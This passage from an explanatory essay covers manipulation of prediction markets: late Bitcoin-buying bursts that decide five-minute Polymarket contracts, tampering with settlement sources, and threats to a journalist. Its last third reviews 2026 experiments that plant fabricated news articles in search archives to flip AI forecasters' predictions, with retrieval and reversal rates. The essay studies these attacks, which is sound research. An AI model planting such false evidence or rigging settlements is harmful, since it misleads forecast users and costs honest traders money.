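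Mancino and colleagues measured accuracy in 679 of Polymarket's largest markets by checking whether the price a week before settlement was within 25 points of the outcome. Of these markets, 515 passed. The Trump contract failed at 66.7%, which may have been a reasonable forecast for a close election. Any honest forecast between 25% and 75% will fail, so we can't use the test to determine whether someone had distorted the price.

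Polymarket's larger mistake was on the popular vote. A week before the election, it gave Trump only a 27.7% chance of winning the most votes nationwide, which he did. So large bets had not made Polymarket too favourable to Trump on every contract.

### Whether distorted prices reach the news

Most manipulators presumably want the prices they create to be reported. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, compared 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language news articles. They found 44,976 "dislocations", which they define as price moves of at least five points accompanied by unusually heavy trading in one direction. They also found 905 sentences in the articles that quoted the odds from a particular Polymarket contract.

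In the days after a dislocation, journalists quoted a market's odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks. The increase was still 27% when Ibrahim and Zaki excluded articles from the day of the move, some of which might have appeared before it. The price moves may not have caused the coverage, because a debate or a court ruling can both make people trade and give journalists something to write about.

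Ibrahim and Zaki report that about 1.4% of dislocations were followed by a press citation within a week, although their breakdowns by topic and by prominence imply a figure just under 3%. The market's existing prominence mattered much more than the size of the price move. Citations followed 0.55% of dislocations in the least prominent fifth of markets and 6.93% in the most prominent fifth.

Prominent markets were also harder to move. A five-point move typically came with about $5,200 of net buying or selling in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,900 in the most prominent fifth. Dividing these amounts by the chance of a citation gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per expected citation in every fifth, so obscure markets were not a cheap way to get into the news. In the most prominent markets, for example, a trader might have to repeat a $56,900 push about 14 times to expect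 one citation.

This is an estimate of the money a trader would need up front. The loss could be smaller, because the trader can sell the contracts later. The estimate also counts every citation as a success for the trader, even if the price had recovered before the journalist looked.

Ibrahim and Zaki did not separate moves that reversed from moves that lasted, so they can't say how often journalists quote a brief distortion, but the timing of the articles is a clue. Among the 630 dislocations with a recorded time for the first citation, 58% were first cited more than a day later. By then, a distortion like the one on TradeSports in October 2004 would have disappeared, while the pushes on Manifold would have mostly persisted. Newspapers did report the TradeSports plunge, but as a suspicious trade, which is presumably not the coverage a manipulator wants.

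News organisations have since begun to build market prices into their coverage. CNN and CNBC announced partnerships with Kalshi in December 2025, and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, announced one with Polymarket in January 2026. A website or television graphic that updates automatically can show a distorted price before any journalist has looked at it. Almost all the articles that Ibrahim and Zaki studied predate these partnerships.

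### Losses, reversals and accuracy

A suspected manipulator's actual loss is a poor measure of the expected cost of manipulation. Trader B paid an average of about 33 cents per dollar of potential payout and lost $6.9 million because Romney lost. If Romney's true chance was 5 to 10 points below that price, as Betfair's prices suggested, the expected loss was only about $1 million to $2 million. Someone deciding whether to try this in another election would care about the expected loss, provided they could afford the worst case.

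The recorded cases probably also make markets look quicker to recover than they are. A price that plunges and returns within minutes is easy to recognise as an attack, but if a manipulator moves a price by six points and it stays there, most people will assume the move reflects new information. Successful manipulations are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record. Intrade's 2012 market is an exception because researchers had account-level records and a second exchange for comparison.

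Accuracy is even harder to judge from individual elections. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 77% and a manipulator holds the price at 70%. This adds 0.0049 to the Brier score on average, but the effect varies so much between elections that it would take nearly 600 of them for the average increase to be twice its standard error. Rhode and Strumpf's Wall Street records contain 52 elections over more than sixty years.

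## Manipulating the outcome or the news instead of the price

Trader B could hold up Romney's price on Intrade but could not change the election result, and lost $6.9 million. Some manipulators can change the result, or the source an exchange uses to settle the contract. Suppose someone buys 10,000 contracts at 8 cents each, for $800, then spends $500 making the event happen. The contracts pay $10,000. The sellers lose $9,200, even though they were right that the event was unlikely. If they had sold more to correct a price that looked too high, they would have lost more.

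This violates the last condition for the market to correct itself, that the contract settles on the truth. The manipulator no longer has to lose money, and the traders who would normally profit from correcting the price lose money to the manipulator instead.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Polymarket settled the contract using the price at the closing instant from an oracle, an outside service that combines prices from many exchanges.

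David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu studied this contract in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. A manipulator can buy "up" contracts, wait until the last few seconds, then buy enough Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange to lift its price above the starting level. The manipulator can sell the Bitcoin afterwards, probably at a small loss. In the median window Bitcoin's price changed by 0.066%, so moving the price slightly could often decide the result.

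The Bitcoin market is much larger than the market in these contracts. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But a manipulator only has to outweigh the other traders for a few seconds.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%, relative to the rest of the window. In the 6% of windows where the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, this final burst was about 3.9 times as large as in other windows.

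About a quarter of the final price move in these close windows reversed within ten seconds of settlement, compared with a tenth in the other windows. Dai, Jia and Yu argue that the effect of real news would have lasted. But most of the average move did last, so much of the late trading was presumably ordinary.

### Near-certain bets that lost

To find likely attacks, the researchers compared the imbalance in the last ten seconds with the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the same window. They labelled the top tenth of windows, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical one. These windows were more common overnight and at weekends, when a given order moves the price further.

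The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a large late burst of Bitcoin trading in its favour. The last two columns cover August to October 2026, after Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

| Chance the market gave the favourite | Underdog wins, ordinary window | Underdog wins, burst in its favour | After the rule change, ordinary window | After the rule change, burst in its favour |
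|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

In the last row, a side priced at 90% or higher ten seconds before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a large burst went against it. The manipulated windows may have included more prices near 90% and fewer near 100%, but that can't explain a 34% loss rate, because these sides would lose at most 10% of the time if the prices were accurate.

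The price became a much worse forecast. A 95% forecast has an average Brier score of about 0.01 if the favourite wins 99% of the time, and about 0.31 if it wins 66% of the time. A burst went against such a strong favourite in 304 windows.

These reversals don't prove intent by themselves, because a large burst of buying raises the price whatever the buyer's motive, and sudden news could also cause such a burst. The case for manipulation depends on the bursts arriving just before settlement and clustering where they could change the result, and on prices partly reversing afterwards.

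### Who made the money

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai, Jia and Yu could calculate the profit of each wallet, or trading account. They identified 821 wallets, about one in 300, as manipulators. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

These totals are less reliable because the researchers chose the wallets by their profits. A wallet qualified if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 across them. Some of the 243,000 wallets would have passed this test by luck, and removing the winners from any group makes the rest look worse. The 821 wallets roughly broke even in ordinary windows, but lucky traders would have done that too. Researchers could separate luck from manipulation by choosing wallets based on half of the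 manipulated windows and checking their profits in the other half.

The $8.2 million is a rough estimate of what the manipulators won on Polymarket. It also leaves out trading fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades, so their actual profit was probably smaller.

### Why hedging is an unlikely explanation

The late trades might have had an innocent purpose. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can hedge by buying Bitcoin. That purchase could push the price above the level at which the contracts pay out without anyone intending it.

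Dai, Jia and Yu give two reasons for rejecting this explanation. First, a contract that is almost certain to pay barely changes in value when Bitcoin's price moves slightly, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, yet the bursts overturned a third of these near-certain results. Second, market makers built up their exposure gradually, to about 1,350 contracts by the start of the last ten seconds, but net buying on Binance was still about zero after 215 seconds, and roughly $1.7 million of it came in the last ten seconds.

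The second argument is weaker than the first. When a contract is near 50 cents in its last few seconds, a tiny move in Bitcoin can decide it, so a hedger might need to trade most heavily then. Hedging could therefore explain some of the late trading when the outcome is close, but it is hard to see how it could start a burst of trading against a 97% favourite.

### How averaging removed the advantage

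On August 7, 2026, Polymarket stopped using a single closing price and began averaging the price over the last 30 seconds, which it extended to 60 seconds a week later. A push limited to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Polymarket had announced the change on July 30, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study.

The extra imbalance at the close had been 30% above its level before the contract launched, and it fell to 13% above that level. The remaining bursts were no longer concentrated in close windows, and they didn't help the underdog. The researchers applied the same profit rule to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after the 60-second average began, those wallets made $8,000 in such windows. We would expect some of that drop if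 luck had helped select those wallets, so the change in results is better evidence than the change in profits.

Averaging would also reduce late hedging, because fewer results remain undecided with ten seconds left. We therefore can't infer the motive for the earlier trades from the effect of the rule change, but the change did stop late bursts of trading from deciding the result. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the full minute instead.

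A longer contract also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same oracle, but the extra imbalance at its close was only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. If Bitcoin follows a random walk, its typical move over fifteen minutes is about 1.7 times its typical move over five, so the price is less often close enough to where it started for a push to change the outcome.

### More liquidity with less information

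Liquidity and accuracy rose together in the Kyle market that illustrated Hanson and Oprea's theory, but Dai, Jia and Yu found that they need not rise together.

When market makers on Binance expect late orders from people who hold Polymarket contracts, they have less reason to treat those orders as news, so they can offer to trade more without moving their prices. At the end of close windows, about 19% more Bitcoin was on offer near the current price than at the end of other windows. But the closing price contained less information about Bitcoin's value, because some of the trades behind it had nothing to do with that value.

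The researchers' model also predicts this loss of information, partly because it assumes that the manipulator replaces a trader who might have known something and that no new informed traders can enter. These assumptions are realistic for the last ten seconds of a five-minute contract, but not for a market that runs for months.

On Polymarket, liquidity near the current price was about 64% lower at the end of close windows than the pattern in other windows would suggest. Anyone selling contracts at that moment risked selling to the person about to decide the result.

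In the model, even people who never trade with a manipulator lose. Suppose someone buys an "up" contract for 50 cents, Bitcoin falls, and then an ordinary trader buys Bitcoin just before the close. That purchase would normally bring the price back to its starting level, but market makers raise the price by less if they suspect the purchase is an attempt at manipulation. In the researchers' numerical example, this lowers the contract buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 47%.

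### When traders control the event

Bitcoin traders can move a settlement price for a few seconds, but employees betting on their own company's project can affect the event itself for months. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a market on whether a project will finish on time. Employees who bet on success have a reason to work harder, and those who bet against it have a reason to cause delays. The model adds up their efforts in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

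log-odds of success = log-odds from the available information + sum of everyone's efforts

Efforts to delay the project count as negative. Opposing efforts usually cancel out only in part, and the part that cancels is wasted. If two traders are equally risk-averse, their net effort pushes towards the less likely result.

Suppose the price is 20%, the optimist believes the chance is 30%, and the pessimist believes it is about 13%. An effort that changes the log-odds by 0.1 changes the probability by 2.1 percentage points in the optimist's view and 1.1 points in the pessimist's, so the optimist has more reason to make the effort. In this model, the net effect is never large enough to make the less likely result the favourite.

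The price in this model reflects everyone's efforts, so it can still be a good forecast of what will happen. But the company may have wanted to know whether the project would finish on time if there were no market, and it can't learn that from the price.

Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, showed how far a market's measured accuracy can differ from its usefulness. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, each have private information. They can trade in turn with an automated market maker like Hanson's, and then they vote. The contract pays the average of their votes, from $0 if both vote No to $1 if both vote Yes. Alice always trades, but Bob may not, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

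If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice's best strategy is to predict the vote, and the price is informative. If he is likely to trade, they can profit by coordinating, even without talking to each other. With b = 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, Alice lowers the price to 20 cents, Bob lowers it to zero, and both vote No, whatever Bob privately believes. Alice makes $47 and Bob makes $22, both paid by the market's sponsor. Alice stops at 20 cents because Bob would earn more by voting against her if she went any lower.

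The final price predicts the vote perfectly, so its Brier score is zero. A sponsor who judged the market by its score would think it was working well, even though the market had corrupted the vote it was supposed to predict.

### Bettors who target the source

A bettor who can't change an event may still be able to change the record used to settle bets on it. In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket settled the contract using a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that a Russian advance appeared on the map, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared.

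The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed that someone had made an unauthorized edit, which staff removed before the next day's work began. The statement didn't mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of November 15–16 in US Eastern time, but 404 Media placed the apparent capture shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was early that morning in Washington.

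Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the total bet at $1.3 million and the highest possible profit at 33,000%, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract. The institute later removed a researcher's name from its website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. This doesn't prove he made the edit for money. The institute corrected the map too late to help people who had correctly bet that the town would hold out.

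Weather stations may be even easier targets. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris briefly jumped, and several new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the city's weather. The French weather service told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), betting on each of those days was more than twice the usual amount.

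Some people online suggested that the culprit had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but NPR (2026) reported that the authorities were still investigating the cause. The temperature soon fell back, but a few warm minutes are enough to decide a contract that pays on the day's highest reading. A Bitcoin contract that settles on one closing price has the same weakness.

The evidence of intent is much clearer when bettors contact the source directly. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how bettors responded to his Times of Israel report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem on March 10. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. Those who had bet No wanted him to write that only fragments had landed.

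The bettors' requests were polite at first. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Another wrote that he and others would lose $900,000 and would spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the threatening messages.

Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. The attempt failed because one reporter refused to give in. The traders who had bet on Yes could not protect him or their money by trading, however much capital they had.

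### False news in markets with counterparties

The bettors also circulated a fake email in which Fabian appeared to agree to a correction. The email could have moved the price even though the article never changed. Traders who knew it was fake could have profited by buying Yes contracts. Counterparties can therefore do more against false news than against a rigged settlement, provided they learn that the news is false before they run out of time or money.

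A denial can quickly reverse most of a hoax's effect on prices, as an example from the cryptocurrency market shows. On September 13, 2021, a press-release service published a false announcement that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin rose from about $175 to more than $230, then lost most of the gain within about an hour as Walmart denied the story.

On May 14, 2015, a false filing on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website announced an offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon for $18.75 a share, nearly three times its market price. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20%, then fell back the same day after the company said it had received no such offer.

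Traders in Avon's shares doubted the offer even before the denial. If they had been sure of it, the price should have risen by nearly 180%. It rose by 20%, which suggests that they gave the offer roughly a one-in-nine chance, although pauses in trading may also have limited the rise. Their doubts kept the distortion small, but only a statement from Avon ended it. Both companies could check the story against their own records and had good reason to respond quickly. Few people could check a rumour about a distant battlefield in this way.

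Paid articles that pose as independent opinion are harder for a company to deny, because they may contain no single false claim to refute. Shimon Kogan, Tobias Moskowitz and Marina Niessner studied such articles in their 2023 paper *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, using cases from an undercover investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stock promoters had secretly paid writers to praise companies on investment websites. The articles increased trading by individual investors and raised share prices.

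After the commission exposed the scheme, investors traded less in response to articles, even genuine ones, on those websites. The managers in Choo and colleagues' study similarly ignored accurate prices because they suspected manipulation.

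## Experiments that plant false articles for AI forecasters to find

Traders doubted the false takeover offer for Avon even before the company denied it. An AI forecaster working alone has to judge a new story itself, often before anyone has denied it. Two experiments in 2026 measured how much false stories change its forecasts. In both, one invented article could reverse most of the forecasts it contradicted, as long as the forecaster read it.

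### How the experiments work

Lu and Zhang took 500 questions from ForecastBench, which collects questions from forecasting sites and scores AI systems on them. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers had to stop their forecasters from reading about them. They built an archive of 17.4 million news articles and let each forecaster search only those that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. They ignored the dates printed on the articles, which ranged from 1995 to 2029.

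The researchers tested three forecasters built on small open models. Two used the same Qwen model. The standard version kept up to ten articles per question, while the cautious version kept up to five and was told to rely on base rates and be sceptical of single-source reports. The third used Hermes, a model from another family. A language model wrote false articles supporting one answer to each question, and the researchers added these to their private copy of the archive.

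Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested larger models and more elaborate systems. They used 183 questions about stock returns, mostly over one or five days, and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Some of their systems searched for news once and made one forecast. Two others were rebuilt versions of systems near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard. In the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, ten AI agents search and forecast separately, and a supervisor reviews their answers. The Grok system, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averages eight separate forecasts from its model.

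In one test, the Grok system predicted that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4% over five days. The researchers then added an invented report that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion. Grok found the report through its own searches and changed its forecast to a fall of 2.4%.

A false article can have this effect only if the system finds it and the model treats it as true. Zhang and Stadie tested the second condition by placing the article at the top of the news given to the model. They tested both conditions together by adding the article to the archive and letting the system search as usual.

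### How far the forecasts moved

Both studies report a reversal rate, the share of forecasts that switched to the manipulator's side after opposing it. When Lu and Zhang pushed the standard Qwen forecaster towards Yes, one article reversed 56% of the opposing forecasts, three reversed 70%, five 74% and ten 89%.

The average probability rose by 13 percentage points with one article and by 27 points with ten. These shifts are large, but the reversal rates sound more dramatic because they count even a small move across 50%.

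After being given the false article, the newer models in Zhang and Stadie's experiment reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the market forecasts that had contradicted it. On stocks, the rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On market questions, it was between 73% and 77% for all four models tested. These figures don't show that newer models are easier to mislead than the small ones in Lu and Zhang's experiment, because the small models had to find the article themselves.

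False articles had less effect on forecasts about the more distant future. In a separate test on 37 stocks, Zhang and Stadie found that one article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts but 54% of opposing 30-day forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's study, five articles reversed 58% of forecasts on Metaculus questions, compared with 74% on Polymarket questions and 79% on Manifold questions. The Metaculus questions had longer horizons, but they also had more detailed settlement rules, which may have made the forecasts harder to reverse.

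### What happens without a false claim

Some forecasts change sides when the forecaster is simply run again. When Lu and Zhang ran the standard Qwen forecaster twice on the same news, 12% of its forecasts crossed 50%. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a plain re-run reversed 17% of the opposing stock forecasts. That rate is high because many forecast returns were close to zero, so a tiny change could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

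Reading more articles can also change a forecast, whatever the articles claim. Lu and Zhang controlled for this by adding five balanced articles, which they had asked the model to write with equal weight on both sides. The table shows how many eligible forecasts crossed 50% in each direction.

| Forecaster | To Yes, five balanced articles | To Yes, five articles favouring Yes | To No, five balanced articles | To No, five articles favouring No |
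|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | 30% | 74% | 17% | 62% |
| Cautious Qwen | 23% | 77% | 24% | 65% |
| Hermes | 32% | 76% | 29% | not tested |

The balanced articles moved forecasts considerably, especially towards Yes in the standard Qwen forecaster. These small models tend to give higher probabilities when they read more articles about an event, even if the articles don't support a higher probability. The difference between the effects of the balanced and one-sided articles is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the false claims. For the standard forecaster, this difference is about 45 percentage points in either direction.

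Lu and Zhang used the balanced control only with five articles, so their single-article result has no matching control. But one balanced article would presumably reverse no more forecasts than five did. If so, at least 26 of the 56 percentage points came from the false article's claims.

The balanced articles were also invented, and at least one was not very balanced. Lu and Zhang's published example says that two regulators had subpoenaed Tether and that its reserves had fallen short by nearly $1 billion. A forecaster that believed this should have raised its estimate of Tether's chance of insolvency. If other balanced articles had the same flaw, the control was too strict, and the false claims had a larger effect than the subtraction suggests.

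As a control, Zhang and Stadie replaced the false article with a real one that the system had not found, from the same two weeks. No manipulator was using the real article to push the forecast in a particular direction, so they counted how often the forecaster's decision changed. For stocks, the possible decisions were up, down, or no call if the expected move was too small to act on. For market questions, a decision changed when the forecast crossed 50%.

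| Article at the top of the model's reading | Stock decisions changed | Market decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| False | 64% | 52% |
| Genuine | 22% | 17% |

The false article also moved the typical stock forecast by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.2 points for the genuine one. Zhang and Stadie conclude that about a third of the effect comes from adding a new document and the rest from the invented claim.

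That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't show that models treat false news as more reliable than true news. The false articles reported events chosen to matter for the question, such as a $2.5 billion fine, which ought to change a forecast for Disney if true. The genuine articles were whatever recent news the system had missed, and most recent news is less important. Comparing false reports with equally dramatic true ones would show whether models discount the false ones at all.

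### Whether the forecasters doubted the story

In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, only 4% to 6% of the written explanations for forecasts expressed any doubt that the invented event had happened, although the instructions had warned that the evidence might be unreliable and asked the model to weigh it critically. The event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts from a system that searched once, and for about 80% of the individual forecasts inside the two larger systems.

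The explanations had to fit into two or three sentences, so they may have left out doubts about the article. Most forecasts still followed the article despite any doubts.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a similar pattern in a small model trained for forecasting. They gave it one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned it but did not follow it on 15%, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%.

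This openness could help readers check a forecast. If the explanation shows that the forecast depends on a $2.5 billion fine, they can look up whether the regulator has announced one, which they couldn't do from the probability alone. But the explanations aren't always this informative. In 23% of the cases where removing a genuine article noticeably changed the forecast, Sarfati and colleagues found no corresponding change in the reasoning.

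The models had some ability to recognise the false articles when asked. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models said yes for 98% of the false passages, but also for 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, a forecaster that reads four genuine passages and one false one will flag nearly three of the five on average, at most one of them false. The models did much better when told that exactly one of the five was false, picking the right one 94% of the time, but nobody can give an AI forecaster that hint when it searches the news.

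The publisher's name made almost no difference in Lu and Zhang's experiment. They labelled the same five articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure websites, or from the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The average forecast rose by 21 to 22 percentage points in each case.

The model may never have seen the publisher's name when it made its forecast, because the system first condenses each article into bullet points and the instructions for this step don't ask for the publisher. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote research reports instead of forecasts, and the authority of the institution named in a false document did affect how often they adopted its conclusion. An AI forecaster that reads complete articles might respond to their sources too.

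Telling a forecaster to be sceptical didn't help much either. The cautious Qwen forecaster moved at least as far as the standard one, partly because its stricter selection removed more of the genuine news. On a scale from 1 to 6, the model gave the false articles an average relevance of 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4. As a result, about 3.7 of the five articles selected for the cautious forecaster were false, compared with 4.1 of the standard forecaster's ten. The warning about single-source reports may also have had little effect because several articles appeared to confirm the same story.

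### Two false articles that disagree

Zhang and Stadie also tested whether a manipulator could make a forecaster too uncertain to be useful. On 41 stock questions, they showed the model two false articles, one suggesting that the shares would rise and the other that they would fall.

The researchers expected the two conflicting articles to produce more forecasts near zero, but there were fewer. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% with only genuine news to 31% with the conflicting articles, about the same as with a single false article. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large with the two articles as without them.

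The forecast for Texas Instruments was a rise of 0.6% when it was based on genuine news alone. The researchers then added two invented reports, one of an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and one of a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. The forecast became a rise of 4.0% when the deal came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. This example is extreme, because the order of the articles usually mattered much less than their content.

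When a second false article contradicted the first, the manipulator could no longer control the direction of the forecasts. Forecasts agreed with the first article 86% of the time when it was the only false one, but only 44% when the second contradicted it. Of the model's 614 explanations, 83% mentioned that the articles conflicted, but none hedged about which way the shares would go.

Part of this apparent confidence may come from the format of the test. The models had to give a single expected return and a direction, with no separate place to report a wide range of possible returns, and were instructed never to refuse a numerical answer. A forecast near zero would have been the natural way to express doubt, and the models mostly didn't give one. But the test can't distinguish high confidence in a 4% rise from a judgment that a 4% rise was slightly more plausible than a 6% fall. The researchers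 didn't try conflicting articles on the market questions, where a forecast of 50% would have expressed uncertainty more clearly.

### How often a system finds the article

A false article can affect a forecast only if the forecaster retrieves it, and systems that searched once usually didn't. Across all 183 stock questions, four of Zhang and Stadie's five single-search systems found the article in 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, which combined keyword search with search by meaning, found it in 15%.

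The researchers compared that fifth system with the larger ones on 60 stock questions, and it found the article in 17% of runs. At least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents found it in 88%, and at least one of the Grok system's eight runs found it in 90%.

The larger systems find more false articles, and more genuine ones, because they search many times with different queries. If each search had an independent 17% chance of finding a particular article, 12 searches would have about an 89% chance of finding it at least once. The AIA Forecaster's agents can make up to 60 searches between them, and the Grok system can make up to 48. Real searches overlap, so they are less effective than independent ones, but both systems can make at least four times as many as the 12 in this example.

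Lu and Zhang's search found 84% of the false articles, although their archive was thousands of times larger than Zhang and Stadie's. The six queries in Lu and Zhang's system returned 20 articles in total, while Zhang and Stadie's single-search systems kept only five passages. Many genuine articles about a large company also compete for those five places. On questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, for example, the false article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when the researchers forced the model to read it, but the system found it in only 5% of runs because genuine price reports ranked higher.

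The next table combines both stages. It shows how often each system found the false article by itself, and how many of the opposing forecasts reversed, including forecasts from runs where the system never found the article.

| Questions | Single search: found | Single search: reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | AIA Forecaster: reversed | Grok system: found | Grok system: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
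| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

About 20% of the single-search stock forecasts reversed even when the system hadn't found the false article, so most of the 33% in the first row would probably have reversed anyway. The AIA Forecaster's identical rate is more worrying, because averaging ten forecasts should reduce random reversals. On the market questions, only about 5% of the single-search forecasts reversed when the system missed the article, so the false articles probably caused most of the reversals in the bottom three rows.

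Political forecasts were the most vulnerable and sports forecasts the least. Even when the researchers showed the false article to a single-search forecaster, it reversed only 51% of opposing sports forecasts, compared with 88% of political ones. Forecasters may have more solid evidence about sports to compare the article with, such as recent results, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

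The table can't show whether the Grok system's design is worse than the AIA Forecaster's, because the Grok system used Grok 4.20, while the AIA Forecaster's results are an average over the other three models. When Zhang and Stadie forced both systems to read the article, the choice of model affected the reversal rates on stocks far more than the choice of system did. With Grok 4.20, the rates were 96% for the AIA Forecaster and 93% for the Grok system. With the other three models, they were 54% and 60%.

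### How far the results apply to systems in use

Neither team published a false article on the open web, for ethical reasons. Zhang and Stadie's systems searched frozen archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, while a real forecaster searches the web through a commercial search engine. The engine might rank an unknown website too low for the forecaster to find it. The web might also contain a denial of the false story, which would help a forecaster that found it. A retrieval rate of 90% in a small archive is therefore a poor guide to how often the original systems would find a particular false story on the web.

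Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt the two leading systems from published descriptions. The rebuilt versions had no live web access and couldn't run code. Bridgewater and xAI may have protections they haven't described.

The researchers also screened their articles. They used a false stock article only if it moved the forecast of a model outside the study in the intended direction. For the market questions, another model checked most of the articles for how strongly they supported their side. A careless hoax would probably reverse fewer forecasts than these articles did.

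Stronger models than those in both studies are now available, and they might be better at resisting false evidence. Earlier experiments on other tasks give mixed support for this hope. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested AI agents on 100 research questions whose answers they could work out by combining several genuine records. Adding one document that simply stated a wrong answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%. The genuine records were still there, so the agents had independent information that could have corrected the mistake. In the research-report experiment by Zhu and colleagues, one misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted a false conclusion from zero to 55%, and adding more documents made little difference.

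In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between models when they manipulated search results to make AI agents recommend particular products and services. The manipulation succeeded in 31% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, in less than 1% with GPT-5.4-mini, and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. So some models can almost completely resist at least one kind of planted evidence.

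That resistance may not carry over to forecasting. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model in the same series as Sonnet 4.6, reversed three-quarters of its opposing stock forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's experiment. A model asked to recommend a product can fall back on well-known brands it learned about in training, but a forecaster has to account for events after its training ended. A report of a surprise fine may be the kind of news it is supposed to find.

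## What planted articles do to the accuracy of AI forecasts

A false article can change many forecasts without making them less accurate on average, because some of those forecasts were already wrong. Measuring the damage therefore requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes. The two 2026 studies did this, and their results seem to conflict. Lu and Zhang found that five false articles per question worsened the Brier score of their cautious Qwen forecaster from 0.184 to 0.372. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Zhang and Stadie found that one false article barely changed direction accuracy on stock questions, which went from 47.9% to 52.2%.

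Both results can be right. Zhang and Stadie's forecasters were no better than a coin toss at predicting short-term stock returns, so they had little accuracy to lose. Lu and Zhang used a measure that depends on how far each forecast moved, and pushed every forecast away from the side it had originally favoured.

### Right when the manipulator is right

Zhang and Stadie chose the direction of each false article without knowing how the shares would move, so the shares moved in the article's direction about half the time. When the researchers separated those cases from the others, they found two large, opposite effects on accuracy that nearly cancelled out.

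| Stock questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Shares moved in the article's direction (96) | 45.6% | 86.0% |
| Shares moved the other way (87) | 50.4% | 14.9% |

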